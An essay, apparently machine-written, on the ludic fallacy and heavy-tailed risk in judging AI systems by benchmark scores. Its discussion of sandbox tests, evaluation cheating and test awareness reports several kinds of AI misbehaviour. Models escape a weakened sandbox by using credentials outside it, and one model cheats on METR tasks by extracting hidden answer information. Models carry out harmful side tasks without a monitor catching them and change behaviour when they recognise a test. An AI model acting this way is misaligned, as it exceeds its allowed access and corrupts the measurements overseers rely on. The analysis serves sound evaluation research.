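# The ludic fallacy and heavy-tailed risk in judging AI systems by benchmark scores

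## What a benchmark score measures and what it is used to justify

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks or prompts with a scoring rule, which researchers and companies use to measure and compare AI systems. The score is the system's average result over the items, usually the share it passes. Developers publish scores with each new model, and buyers compare models by them. Lawmakers have begun to rely on them too. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review of about 110 critical studies by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, points out that the EU AI Act provides for the use of benchmarks in setting accuracy and robustness requirements for high-risk systems and in deciding which general-purpose models carry systemic risk.

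People often use benchmark scores to judge what a system can do, but they also treat them as grounds for trusting that it will not do serious harm. One objection to this second use draws on two ideas from Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes about probability. The first is the ludic fallacy, the mistake of treating real uncertainty as if it had the fixed rules and known odds of a game. The second is his distinction between quantities whose averages settle quickly and heavy-tailed ones, in which a few extreme cases can make up most of the total. If a benchmark is a kind of game and the harm from AI systems is heavy-tailed, a good average on a test may carry little information about the worst harms.

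### Items, scoring rules and averages

Eriksson and colleagues divide a benchmark into a test dataset and a metric. The dataset is separate from the system's training data, and each item typically pairs an input with the output the designers want. The metric is the rule for scoring outputs, and it usually reduces the system's whole performance to one number.

A toy benchmark might have five questions about medicine doses. Each answer gets 1 if it agrees with a pharmacist's key and 0 otherwise. With n items and results x₁ to xₙ, the benchmark score is (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)/n. A system that gets only the third question wrong has the results 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 and a score of 4/5, or 80%. The score is the same whether the wrong answer is a trivial rounding error or a tenfold overdose.

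Those five questions stand in for all the dose questions that users might ask the system. The score is a sample average, meaning an average over a few cases that is used to estimate the average over all of them. This estimate relies on the law of large numbers. If the cases are independent random draws from one population with a finite average, the sample average converges on the population average as the sample grows. The average of ten rolls of a die can easily be 3 or 4, but the average of ten thousand rolls will rarely be more than 0.05 away from 3.5.

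The typical error in a score on pass-or-fail items is √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the true pass rate and n is the number of items. If the true rate is 80%, the score will typically be off by about 4 percentage points on a test of 100 items and by about 0.4 on a test of 10,000. Halving the error takes four times as many items.

This makes averages attractive to anyone who has to judge a system without understanding how it works, because all they need is enough cases. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, trace how the field came to organise itself around such numbers. Before 1987, by their account, AI researchers had competing theories of intelligence and no shared standard for settling disputes. Funders, above all the US defence research agency DARPA, then pushed the field towards shared datasets, held-out test items and automatic scoring, which let researchers compare methods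 without first agreeing on what intelligence is. Lotfi and colleagues criticise how far benchmarks now dominate, but still call this an unusually effective choice.

The law of large numbers requires draws from the population of interest, but people write or select most benchmark items rather than sampling them from that population. The law also applies only to the average of whatever the tester records. A tester who records passes and failures gets a good estimate of the pass rate, but not of how much damage the failures do.

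### Capability benchmarks and safety benchmarks

Capability benchmarks measure what a system can do. Safety benchmarks measure how often it does something it should not do, or how often it declines to. Anthropic published a result of each kind when it released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, and Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports both. The model rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 already published software vulnerabilities. To test safety, Anthropic ran it through more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate a program. Most of the scenarios had no solution except escape. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files placed outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5.

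Both scores are a count divided by the number of items, but readers want quite different things from them. A tool that finds nine bugs in ten is useful, and missing the tenth leaves the code no worse than if nobody had run the tool. With the sandbox figure, readers care almost entirely about the remaining scenarios, of which there are at least 55, and about what a system does after it steps outside its limits.

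Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, argue that safety benchmarks differ from capability benchmarks in being normative, since someone has to decide what counts as harm, and sociotechnical, since harm depends on who uses a system and for what. In their example, OpenAI's GPT-5 beats the much older GPT-2 on any measure of knowledge or coherence, yet a safety assessor may judge it worse because it could help to design a weapon and GPT-2 could not. Lotfi and colleagues argue that benchmark gains tracked real progress while the goal was intelligent behaviour, but that researchers have not yet established the same link when the goal is a safe system.

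Despite these differences, most safety benchmarks have kept the form of the older capability tests. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 of them and found that 79% rely mainly or solely on the proportion of passes and failures. Only 36 distinguish between levels of severity, and 81% cover only risks that their designers defined in advance. Many benchmark designers also present the share of failures in their test as the "probability" of unsafe behaviour. The reviewers object to this and recommend "observed frequency" or "sample proportion", which do not imply that the rate holds outside the test.

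The test conditions developers choose show what each kind of score is for. In its August update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI explains that it runs capability assessments at maximum reasoning effort to get an upper bound on what the model can do. It runs safety evaluations at the lowest reasoning setting available to users, because that setting accounts for the vast majority of use. Testing safety at that setting is a sensible way to estimate typical behaviour, but it means the published safety figures describe ordinary use by design, while a capability score describes something nearer to an extreme.

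Capability scores are mostly used to rank systems. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that in November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index with a score of 65. Both companies cite that index. If the ranking is slightly wrong, a customer buys the second-best model. Safety scores can help justify releasing a system at all. When OpenAI described its preparations for releasing GPT-6 Astra, a model with strong hacking abilities, it reported results from a set of cyber jailbreak tests, which use prompts meant to get round a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, up from 59% for the previous model. OpenAI listed this as one of several layers of protection, alongside automatic filters and the detection of misuse after the fact.

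### One figure from a system card

Most of these numbers reach the public in a system card, a document describing a model, the tests its developer ran before release and the safeguards the developer added. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, covers topics including chemical and biological weapons, hacking, responses to harmful requests and the model's conduct as an agent carrying out tasks on a computer.

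The October 2026 card for a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, provides a good example of a safety score. Anthropic's summary of the card (Anthropic, 2026) describes a test of 600 single requests about elections, modelled on patterns in real use. Half were harmful, such as requests to spread false information about how to vote, and half were legitimate questions. Anthropic ran the test through the interface that outside software developers use, with no added instructions, and on its own website, where the model works under standing instructions. Haiku 5.5 responded safely to all 300 harmful requests in both settings. It refused 0.33% of the legitimate ones, or one in 300.

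The test measured the share of safe responses to 300 particular requests, each made in a single message. Anthropic drew a conclusion about as narrow as the measurement, that the model responded safely to every harmful request and that the difference in needless refusals from the previous Haiku, which had refused none, is within the margin of error. A second test used longer conversations, in which another AI model played a user who tried over several messages to get Claude to break the rules. Claude responded appropriately throughout in 99% of conversations in the first setting and 98% in the second, slightly below its perfect score on harmful requests made in a single message.

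An average can also hide large differences between its parts. In the same summary, Anthropic reports on prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in an email or web page that the model will read. An attacker's overall chance of succeeding within 15 attempts was 7.1%, but it was 0.2% for coding tasks and 24.4% for tasks in which the model operates a computer through its screen. A company that wanted Haiku 5.5 for screen work would greatly underestimate its risk if it relied on the overall figure.

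The summary also gives Anthropic's much broader judgment that the risk of Haiku 5.5 causing catastrophic harm, by acting in ways the company did not intend, is low. Anthropic supports this with tests other than the election score, including one in which the model tried to carry out a harmful side task without an automated monitor catching it. With its reasoning hidden from the monitor, Haiku 5.5 succeeded 6% of the time on one version of the test, against 49% for Opus 5.5. The risk rating and the scores do not always change together. In August 2026 Anthropic had raised its general estimate of this risk from "very low" to "low", citing incidents during cybersecurity testing that left it less certain. A month later Opus 5.5 scored slightly worse than its predecessor on the share of harmless responses to single requests, but the assessment did not change.

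It is hard to reconstruct from outside how a developer turns many results into a one-word rating. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the commentator Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards at length, thinks that such decisions come down to "vibes" once the data are in, though he thinks most of them turn out well and tentatively accepts the "low" rating for Mythos 5.2. Developers also warn against reading too much into good results. In a 9 September revision to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI wrote that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

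It would therefore be unfair to attribute to either company the crude inference that because the model passed, a catastrophe is unlikely. The inference is still tempting. Writing about an earlier model in *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz argued that if a model aces every test for some property, either we should presume it has the property or we needed better tests. Someone who accepts that reasoning for arithmetic may well apply it to safety.

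### The argument against relying on scores

The case against the inference can be stated in four premises. This version is a reconstruction that combines Taleb's two ideas with the criticism of benchmarks, so its wording should not be attributed to any single author.

1. A benchmark score is an average over a closed set of tasks.
2. Trust in a system concerns the total harm that it may do in use.
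3. Rare, severe events may dominate that total.
4. Such events are too rare, or too unlike the test, to appear in the sample.

Therefore a benchmark score is weak ground for trusting that a system will not cause a catastrophe.

The first premise is close to a definition, although "closed" adds that the designers fix the tasks and the possible results before the test begins. The second is a claim about what trust means, and it would be wrong for someone who only wants to know whether a model will usually summarise a contract correctly. The third is a claim about the world, and it needs evidence about how harms from AI are distributed.

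The fourth premise contains two separate reasons, rarity and unlikeness. If a certain failure occurs once in a million uses, a test of 300 items has about a 0.03% chance of catching it, while ten million uses would produce around ten cases. A larger test would help with rarity but would cost more. It would not fix unlikeness, since a million more election questions would not show what a model does with a company's passwords. Unlikeness is a problem for the linking assumption, the claim that behaviour in the test represents behaviour in use. Anthropic has acknowledged another problem with that assumption. According to Help Net Security, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which share one underlying model, expressed suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model that they were being evaluated, which the company says makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

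The conclusion has a weak and a strong version, and critics of benchmarks can slip from one to the other without noticing. In the weak version, a good score still leaves an unacceptably large chance of catastrophe, so a sensible decision needs other evidence too. In the strong version, learning a system's score should hardly change anyone's estimate of that chance. The weak version is compatible with the "may" in the third premise. The strong version depends heavily on the fourth premise, because it requires that dangerous systems do about as well on the test as safe ones.

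Suppose one system in ten has a hidden fault that would lead to disaster, and 99% of sound systems pass a certain safety test. If 95% of the faulty systems also pass, a pass lowers the chance of a fault only from 10% to about 9.6%, which is the situation the strong version describes. If only 20% of the faulty systems pass, a pass lowers the chance to about 2.2%. That is a large reduction, but 2.2% may still be far too high for a fault this serious.

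## The ludic fallacy and how far a benchmark is a game

Taleb introduced the ludic fallacy, named after *ludus*, the Latin for game, in *The Black Swan* (2007), a book about rare events with very large effects. In a draft of the chapter *The Ludic Fallacy, or the Uncertainty of the Nerd*, he writes that uncertainty in real life has little in common with the "sterilized" uncertainty of exams and games. The book's *Glossary* defines the fallacy as "basing studies of chance on the narrow world of games and dice", and adds that in real life people are also unsure of the rules. A benchmark is an exam for an AI system, so it seems an obvious target for this criticism.

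### The casino and the coin

Taleb's main example is a Las Vegas casino, where he attended a meeting on risk held by a think tank with US Defense Department sponsorship. He had planned to tell the meeting that a casino was the wrong place to discuss risk. In a casino you know the rules and can work out the odds, no bet pays a million times the stake, and nobody alters the roulette wheel during play. The house spreads its bets over so many tables that one lucky gambler hardly affects its takings.

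Taleb then learned that the casino's worst losses and near misses had come from events outside its risk models. A tiger maimed a performer in its main show, which cost the casino about $100 million. A contractor, angry about the settlement the casino had offered him for an injury, tried to blow up the building. An employee responsible for sending the tax authorities forms on gamblers' winnings hid them under his desk for years, and the casino received a huge fine and nearly lost its licence. Kidnappers took the owner's daughter, and he broke gambling laws by paying the ransom with the casino's money. The casino had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on gambling theory and surveillance, but Taleb estimates that the events outside its models outweighed the risks inside them by close to 1,000 to 1.

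Taleb calls that ratio a back-of-the-envelope figure, does not show his working and counts disasters that never happened, such as the bombing. The modelled risks may have been small because the casino managed them well. Once a firm controls its known dangers, most of its remaining losses will come from elsewhere, even if its engineers have made no mistakes. Still, the example shows that a firm can understand its games very well and know little about what might close it down.

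The chapter's other example is a conversation with two invented characters, an engineer turned actuary called Dr John and a street-smart dealmaker called Fat Tony. Taleb asks them to assume that a coin is fair, tells them it has landed heads 99 times in a row, and asks for the chance of tails on the next throw. Dr John says one half, while Fat Tony says no more than 1%, because the coin must be loaded.

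The arithmetic supports Fat Tony. A fair coin lands heads 99 times in a row with probability 1/2⁹⁹, or about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰. Suppose you initially thought there was only a one-in-a-billion chance that the coin was a trick coin that always lands heads. By Bayes' rule, you multiply those starting odds by how many times more likely 99 heads are with a trick coin than with a fair one. The odds in favour of a trick coin are then about 6 × 10²⁰ to 1.

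Dr John's answer of one half is right if the coin is fair, as Taleb told him to assume. He would go wrong only if he bet on tails at even odds with a real coin that had the same record.

### What the error is

Someone commits the ludic fallacy when they calculate a probability inside a model with listed outcomes, fixed rules and known odds, and then use it as the probability for the real situation, with no allowance for the model being wrong. Let D be a disaster and M the claim that the model is right in everything that matters. Then:

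P(D) = P(D | M) × P(M) + P(D | not M) × P(not M)

The fallacy is to report P(D | M), the chance of disaster if the model is right, as though it were P(D), the overall chance of disaster. Suppose the model's estimate of the chance of disaster is one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model omits something important, and in that case the chance of disaster is one in a hundred. The overall chance is then about one in 10,000, a hundred times the model's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the model is wrong. The 1% and the one in a hundred are both guesses, which is probably why people leave such numbers out.

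The idea goes back to a well-known distinction that the economist Frank Knight drew in 1921 between risk, which people can compute, and uncertainty, which they cannot. Paul Davidson argued in 2010 that Taleb's account of uncertainty is equivalent to Knight's, according to an abstract in MacTutor's *Reviews of Taleb's Black Swan*, a set of extracts on a history of mathematics website. Taleb dismisses Knight's distinction as artificial because he thinks computable risks hardly exist outside casinos and laboratories. That claim is too strong. Selling life insurance is not a game, yet *The Fourth Quadrant*, a later essay by Taleb (2008), uses insurers' tables of life expectancy as an example of well-behaved uncertainty.

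### Errors that look similar

People who distrust benchmarks often treat several different complaints as one. One of these is overfitting, in which a system learns the quirks of its training examples instead of the general pattern. A system that has memorised 500 practice questions about medicine doses might score 99% on those and 70% on new questions of the same kind. The new questions would reveal the overfitting but not a ludic fallacy, because they belong to the same game as the old ones.

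A measure can also become unreliable because people start aiming at it, an effect known as Goodhart's law. If a call centre pays its staff for keeping calls short, staff will hang up on customers with difficult problems, and short calls will stop being a sign of good service. The ludic fallacy does not depend on anyone reacting to the measure, and the casino's risk model played no part in causing the tiger attack.

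Distribution shift, a difference between the cases in a test and the cases in use, is harder to separate from the ludic fallacy. A hospital might test a dose calculator on adults' prescriptions and then use it on a children's ward. The fallacy is a mistake in reasoning about the cases, so a hospital that notices the difference and runs new tests with children's prescriptions has faced distribution shift without committing the fallacy.

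People can know every possible outcome of a game without knowing the odds. If an urn holds red and black balls in an unknown proportion, every draw will still be red or black, and a few hundred draws will give a good enough estimate of the proportion for most purposes. A benchmark is like the urn because nobody knows a system's pass rate beforehand. It therefore differs from roulette, where the odds are known, though it may resemble roulette in that its designers have fixed the possible outcomes.

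### Comparing benchmarks with games

Taleb's casino example suggests five features of a game to look for in a test: the possible outcomes are listed, the rules stay fixed, one round does not affect the next, the scoring is known, and the stakes are capped.

| Feature | Multiple-choice test | Refusal test | Test of an agent with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed outcomes | Yes, the answer options | Only once a grader has sorted free text into safe and unsafe | No, the possible sequences of actions are too many to list |
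| Fixed rules | Yes | Yes, often one message and one reply | Partly, since the environment may allow moves its designers did not foresee |
| Independent rounds | Yes, if each question starts afresh | Yes for single messages, no within a long conversation | Yes between runs if the tester resets the machine, no within a run |
| Known scoring | Yes, an answer key | Partly, since borderline replies depend on the grader | Partly, since a check of the final result can miss harm done on the way |
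| Capped stakes | Yes, one mark | Yes, one mark | Only while the sandbox holds |

A multiple-choice test is a game in every respect, but the work it stands in for usually is not. A nurse who asks a system about a dose does not offer it four options. She may act on the answer before anyone checks it, and a wrong answer can seriously harm a patient, where on the test it would only lose a mark. The score is still useful to her hospital, especially if it is low, because a system that cannot pick the right dose from four options is unlikely to produce it unaided. A high score needs more support from other evidence, because the system might choose well from a list and still do badly without one.

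Refusal tests have fixed rules too, and people who want something harmful from a system have no reason to follow them. Anthropic tested Claude Haiku 5.5 with 300 harmful election requests, each sent in a single message. A real user can rephrase a request, try again the next day or copy a wording that worked for somebody else. Failures are then no longer independent, because one successful wording can produce thousands of them. Developers know this, and some of their tests relax the rules. Anthropic, for example, also tested Haiku 5.5 in longer conversations.

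An agent with tools can run commands, edit files and send messages, so nobody can list beforehand everything it might do, and testers have to decide which actions to look for. In the sandbox scenarios for Claude Mythos 5.2, the published figure was a count of uses of credentials or files placed outside the sandbox, and an agent could do harm in other ways. The steps within a run depend on one another, as they do in real work, so an early mistake can spoil everything that follows. But unlike a company whose agent has leaked its customers' passwords, a tester can wipe the machine and start again.

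Tests of agents are the least like games of the three, so they probably reveal the most about how systems perform in actual use. They are also harder to score and repeat. Researchers need listed outcomes and fixed rules to compare systems, so a designer who gives these up for realism makes comparison harder. Even a very realistic test covers only the scenarios its designer chose.

### When the test is the real task

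Chess shows that a benchmark can be a game and still be a sound test. Players are rated on their results, usually under the Elo system, in which a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76% of the points in their games. Having a chess program play many rated games is a good way to measure its strength. The test has all five features of a game, but so does the activity it is meant to predict, so relying on it does not commit the ludic fallacy.

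A chess rating can mislead when someone uses it to draw conclusions about anything beyond the game. A chess robot with a mechanical arm could win every game and still injure the child sitting opposite by gripping a finger along with a piece. Its rating would be accurate but would give no information about whether the child was safe.

Taleb's draft chapter includes a similar example, which he credits to his colleague Mark Spitznagel. Fighters who train for organised competitions learn to ignore whatever the rules forbid, such as a knife, so the gold medallists might be the most vulnerable people in a real fight. Taleb offers no evidence for this, and a judo champion would presumably do better than most people in a street fight. Skill learned within the rules often partly carries over to situations outside them. This is compatible with the weak version of the case against benchmarks, that too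 much risk remains despite a good score, but not with the strong version, that the score gives almost no information about the risk.

Many tests of AI systems are more realistic than a game but more limited than the real task. Rediscovering published software vulnerabilities, as Mythos 5.2 did in Anthropic's test, is close to the job of finding new ones. But a test made of published vulnerabilities cannot include kinds that nobody has found.

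### Levesque on common and rare cases

In *Common Sense, the Turing Test, and the Quest for Real AI* (2017), a book excerpt in the magazine Nautilus, the computer scientist Hector Levesque applies Taleb's ideas to AI. He describes an "engineering strategy" for producing intelligent behaviour, in which builders handle the most common cases first, then slightly less common ones, and stop when they have covered perhaps 99.9%. Levesque accepts that this works for bridges and rockets, and for children learning to walk or talk. He argues that it fails where events are extremely rare individually but significant together, and he takes Taleb's black swans to be events of this kind. Builders who work down from the common cases may never reach these events, even though their statistics look good.

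He illustrates this with an imaginary collection of a trillion numbers whose average someone has to estimate by sampling. The first ten numbers drawn average 100. After a thousand draws, a value of one million turns up and raises the average to about 1,000. After a million draws, a value of 10 billion raises it to about 10,000, where it stays until the billionth draw, and by then almost anyone would trust it. The true average is 100,000, because the collection includes 1,000 numbers of around 100 trillion.

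Levesque then asks the reader to imagine that each number is a new technology's death toll in one simulated year. The technology is meant to deal with a problem that kills 36,000 people a year. After a billion simulations, it seems to save an average of 26,000 lives a year, but it is actually nearly three times as deadly as the original problem. Levesque admits that no technology could kill 100 trillion of anything.

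The numbers are invented, so they show only that a sample can mislead in this way, not that AI failures are distributed like this. The example also doesn't involve a ludic fallacy in the strict sense, because every draw comes from the right collection and the only problem is that there are too few draws. Levesque therefore supports the claim that severe failures may be too rare to appear in a test, while the casino example supports the separate claim that they may be too unlike the test.

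His use of "black swan" is also looser than Taleb's. In *On the Plumage of Birds*, the prologue to the book, Taleb requires that nothing in the past could convincingly point to the event. He calls extreme events that people can partly anticipate, such as earthquakes, "gray swans." Many of the AI failures that worry testers most are gray swans. For example, Anthropic tests whether a model can help with chemical weapons because people have already foreseen that danger.

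### The statisticians' reply

*The American Statistician* ran several articles on *The Black Swan* in 2007, and MacTutor reproduces extracts from them. The journal's editors, Peter Westfall and Joseph Hilbe, recommended the book for its ideas but accused Taleb of making the mistake he warns against. They wrote that he had observed a few statisticians who avoided outliers and concluded that all statisticians did. Aaron Brown, a friend of Taleb's, thought he was "maybe 20 percent wrong", but that this was enough to make him badly overstate his case on matters central to statistics.

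Robert Lund's criticism is the most relevant to benchmarks. He agreed that extremes are often more important than averages, but he asked what exactly is being modelled in the casino example and what the sampled data represent. A model of gambling losses omits kidnappings because they are not gambling losses, and a casino can use it for that purpose without error. The same two questions are a good way to start interpreting a benchmark score.

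Lund's point leads to a more general objection, that the charge is too broad. Every model and every test leaves things out, so if that is a fallacy, all of science commits it. Christian Robert, a statistician who also reviewed the book, warned that encouraging total mistrust of science pushes people towards charlatans with ready answers.

In his reply in the journal, Taleb conceded that the book criticises statistics only in "a very narrow (but consequential) set of circumstances". He praised its success with measurement errors, gambling and thermodynamics, and in fields where mistakes do little damage. In a psychology experiment, for instance, an extreme result counts as one observation and has no further effect. This position is hard to reconcile with the tone of a book that calls the bell curve a "Great Intellectual Fraud", but it is much easier to defend. It also exempts pass rates from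 the criticism, since a failed item counts once however bad the failure is.

The following year Taleb put most of the blame on the users of statistical tools. He reported that statisticians at a conference panel on black swans had distinguished the people who design these tools from people in other fields who learn them from textbooks without understanding them. He agreed, and counted regulators and risk managers among the "blind users". Readers who take a developer's narrow benchmark result as a general promise of safety make a similar mistake.

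The statistician Andrew Gelman had a different answer to the charge that all models simplify. He wrote in a blog post, *Dennis Lindley’s and Christian Robert’s reviews of The Black Swan* (2009), that the model is never true in any area he had worked on, but that a statistician can check it against the data, find important features it fails to capture, and change it. Gelman was broadly sympathetic to Taleb, and when he reread his own 2007 review after the financial crisis, he concluded in *Taleb + 3.5 years* that Taleb had been right about a lot.

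Gelman's method works for the coin. A run of 99 heads is implausible under the fair-coin model, and Fat Tony is in effect checking the model against that data. The casino is more difficult because checking a model reveals only the errors that show up in the collected data. The betting record contained nothing about tigers, so no record of bets, however long, would have shown that the gambling model omitted them.

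Taleb writes in his prologue that models are "not always wrong", but that people do not know beforehand where a model will be wrong, and that the mistakes can be severe. It is therefore reasonable to call a simplification a fallacy when the things left out could change the decision and the person deciding has no grounds outside the model for treating them as negligible.

By this standard, a casino may use its gambling model to set betting limits but should not use it to choose its insurance. Someone choosing an AI model to answer voters' questions can reasonably use Haiku 5.5's perfect score on 300 harmful requests, if they remember that 300 is a small number. They would commit the fallacy if they cited the same score as a reason to let the model run a hospital's computers. They might have a good case if they also strictly limited what the model could reach, because those limits would be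 a reason that doesn't depend on the test.

The condition also puts a burden on critics. Something nobody thought of might always happen, whether or not people use a system, so a critic should give some reason to believe that the omitted events are likely enough, or bad enough, to change the decision. People disagree about how strong that reason has to be. Taleb puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that something is safe, and points out that nobody needs evidence that a gun is loaded before refusing to play Russian roulette.

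## When a test's own assumptions fail

A possible error in a model is more worrying the more likely it is and the more harm it could hide. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) applies this to particle accelerators, which some people feared might destroy the Earth. Suppose a safety report calculates that the chance of disaster is one in a billion. That figure holds only if the report's reasoning is sound, and among a billion arguments that look sound, many will have hidden flaws. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster if the flaw exists, the overall risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

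### Counting the chance that a test is invalid

The same sum works for a test of an AI system. With the numbers from the earlier example, a one-in-a-million risk if the test is valid and a 1% chance that it is invalid, in which case the risk is 1%, the overall risk is:

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00010099

This is about one in 10,000. Changing the inputs one at a time shows which of them matter.

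| Risk implied by the test | Chance the test is invalid | Risk if it is invalid | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1% | 1% | about 1 in 9,900 |
| 1 in a billion | 1% | 1% | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 1% | about 1 in 91,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1% | 0.01% | about 1 in 500,000 |

A test result a thousand times better hardly changes the overall risk. A tester can lower that risk only by making the test less likely to be invalid or by limiting the damage the system could do if the test is invalid.

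The risk if the test is invalid is the hardest number to estimate. An invalid test gives no information, so a natural starting estimate is the risk people would have assigned to the system before testing it. The estimate should be higher if whatever invalidated the test also makes the system more dangerous, as when the system behaved well only because it recognised the test.

To gauge how often scientific arguments are flawed, Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They treat this as a minimum, since a paper can contain a serious error without being retracted. They also distinguish errors of theory, modelling and calculation. Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954, involved a modelling error. Its designers understood the relevant physics, but their model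 left out the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7, and the explosion was 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8.

Ord and colleagues accept that, in general, uncertainty about an argument could just as well mean that the true risk is lower, but they point out that when an estimate is already close to zero, almost any alternative is higher. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, a legal paper from 2017, mentions a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference on catastrophic risks, though nobody can be that confident of having made no mistake in the algebra.

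Another objection is that the argument would rule out every action, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that without any plausible mechanism, holding on to the pencil is just as likely to end it, so the two risks cancel out. They also apply the argument to themselves. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and people should take the one-in-a-billion figure at face value, the remaining 10% raises the estimate to about one in ten million.

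The correction matters only when the calculated risk is very small. It might turn 10% into 10.001%, a negligible change. Most published safety scores are also too large for it to matter. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, stepped outside its limits in 3.1% of sandbox scenarios, and adding one in 10,000 would raise that figure only to 3.11%. The correction becomes important when someone infers from such scores that a catastrophe is very unlikely.

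### Faulty items and faulty grading

AI developers have recently published much evidence about how often the assumptions behind their tests fail. Some of the clearest concerns SWE-bench, a test of coding ability. Each item is a real problem from a public software project. The system writes a fix, and automatic checks that it cannot see test whether the fix works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recounts the test's history. The original 2023 version had many faulty items, so OpenAI worked with software engineers to review 1,699 items, assigning three engineers to each. In August 2024 it released 500 of the items as SWE-bench Verified.

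In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on that version too. It had audited the 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and OpenAI found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, or about 16% of the whole benchmark. In most of the faulty problems, the checks required a detail that the problem never mentioned, such as a particular name for a new function, and so rejected fixes that worked.

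OpenAI also found contamination, meaning that models' training data included test material. Every leading model it tested could reproduce details of some problems or their official solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it recalled the software's release notes, which supplied the missing detail.

OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. The best pass rate on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those passes may reflect real skill, because a working fix can happen to satisfy an overly strict check. But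 for 9.4% of all tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the checks were weak enough to pass an incomplete fix.

Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, a very difficult mathematics benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of them, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Epoch released a corrected version in June, and its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the final share of problems with errors as 42%. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12.

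Many of the faults in the coding tests made models look less capable than they were. This does little harm to a ranking if it affects all models about equally. It is more serious when a developer relies on a low score to show that a model cannot yet do something dangerous. OpenAI tracks coding ability partly for this purpose under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. Contamination and weak checks instead make models look more capable than they are.

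None of these percentages can serve as the 1% in the calculation. A benchmark with many broken items may still put models in the right order, and faults in coding tests are weak evidence about tests of harmful requests. In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) studied 26 popular benchmarks and listed 57 ways a benchmark could mislead someone making a real decision. All 26 had significant weaknesses in at least one area, such as correctness or how long the results stay meaningful. But their estimates of how likely each failure is are expert judgments, which assume that a failure will happen unless the benchmark's designers have taken steps against it. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it does not measure how often tests fail.

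### How METR counted cheating

Even when the items are sound, a score can depend heavily on how the testers count unexpected behaviour. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran into this problem in June when estimating the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden information about the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

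METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave an estimate of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. When it excluded the cheating attempts, the estimate rose to 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. When it counted them as successes, the estimate was over 270 hours.

The 71-hour estimate lies well outside the normal method's interval of 5 to 40 hours. That interval accounts for chance variation under one scoring rule, but not for the possibility that another rule would be more appropriate. A reader who saw only the interval would therefore greatly underestimate the measurement's uncertainty.

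METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. This was a reasonable way to handle a failed measurement, although the other scores came from OpenAI.

METR was also somewhat reassured that Sol's misbehaviour was so easy to see, which suggested that OpenAI would notice worse tendencies too. METR would be more worried if a future model showed much less misbehaviour, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

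### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. If the model then behaves differently, the linking assumption may fail.

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, published experiments on whether a model behaves differently when it thinks it might be in a test. They added or removed passages in the model's written reasoning where it considered this possibility. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), this changed how often the model took covert actions. Because the researchers altered the reasoning themselves, the result is better evidence of cause and effect than a correlation between mentioning tests and behaving well in them.

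Newer work shows that many models can recognise tests when asked to. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. They scored the answers by the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest from each company did best.

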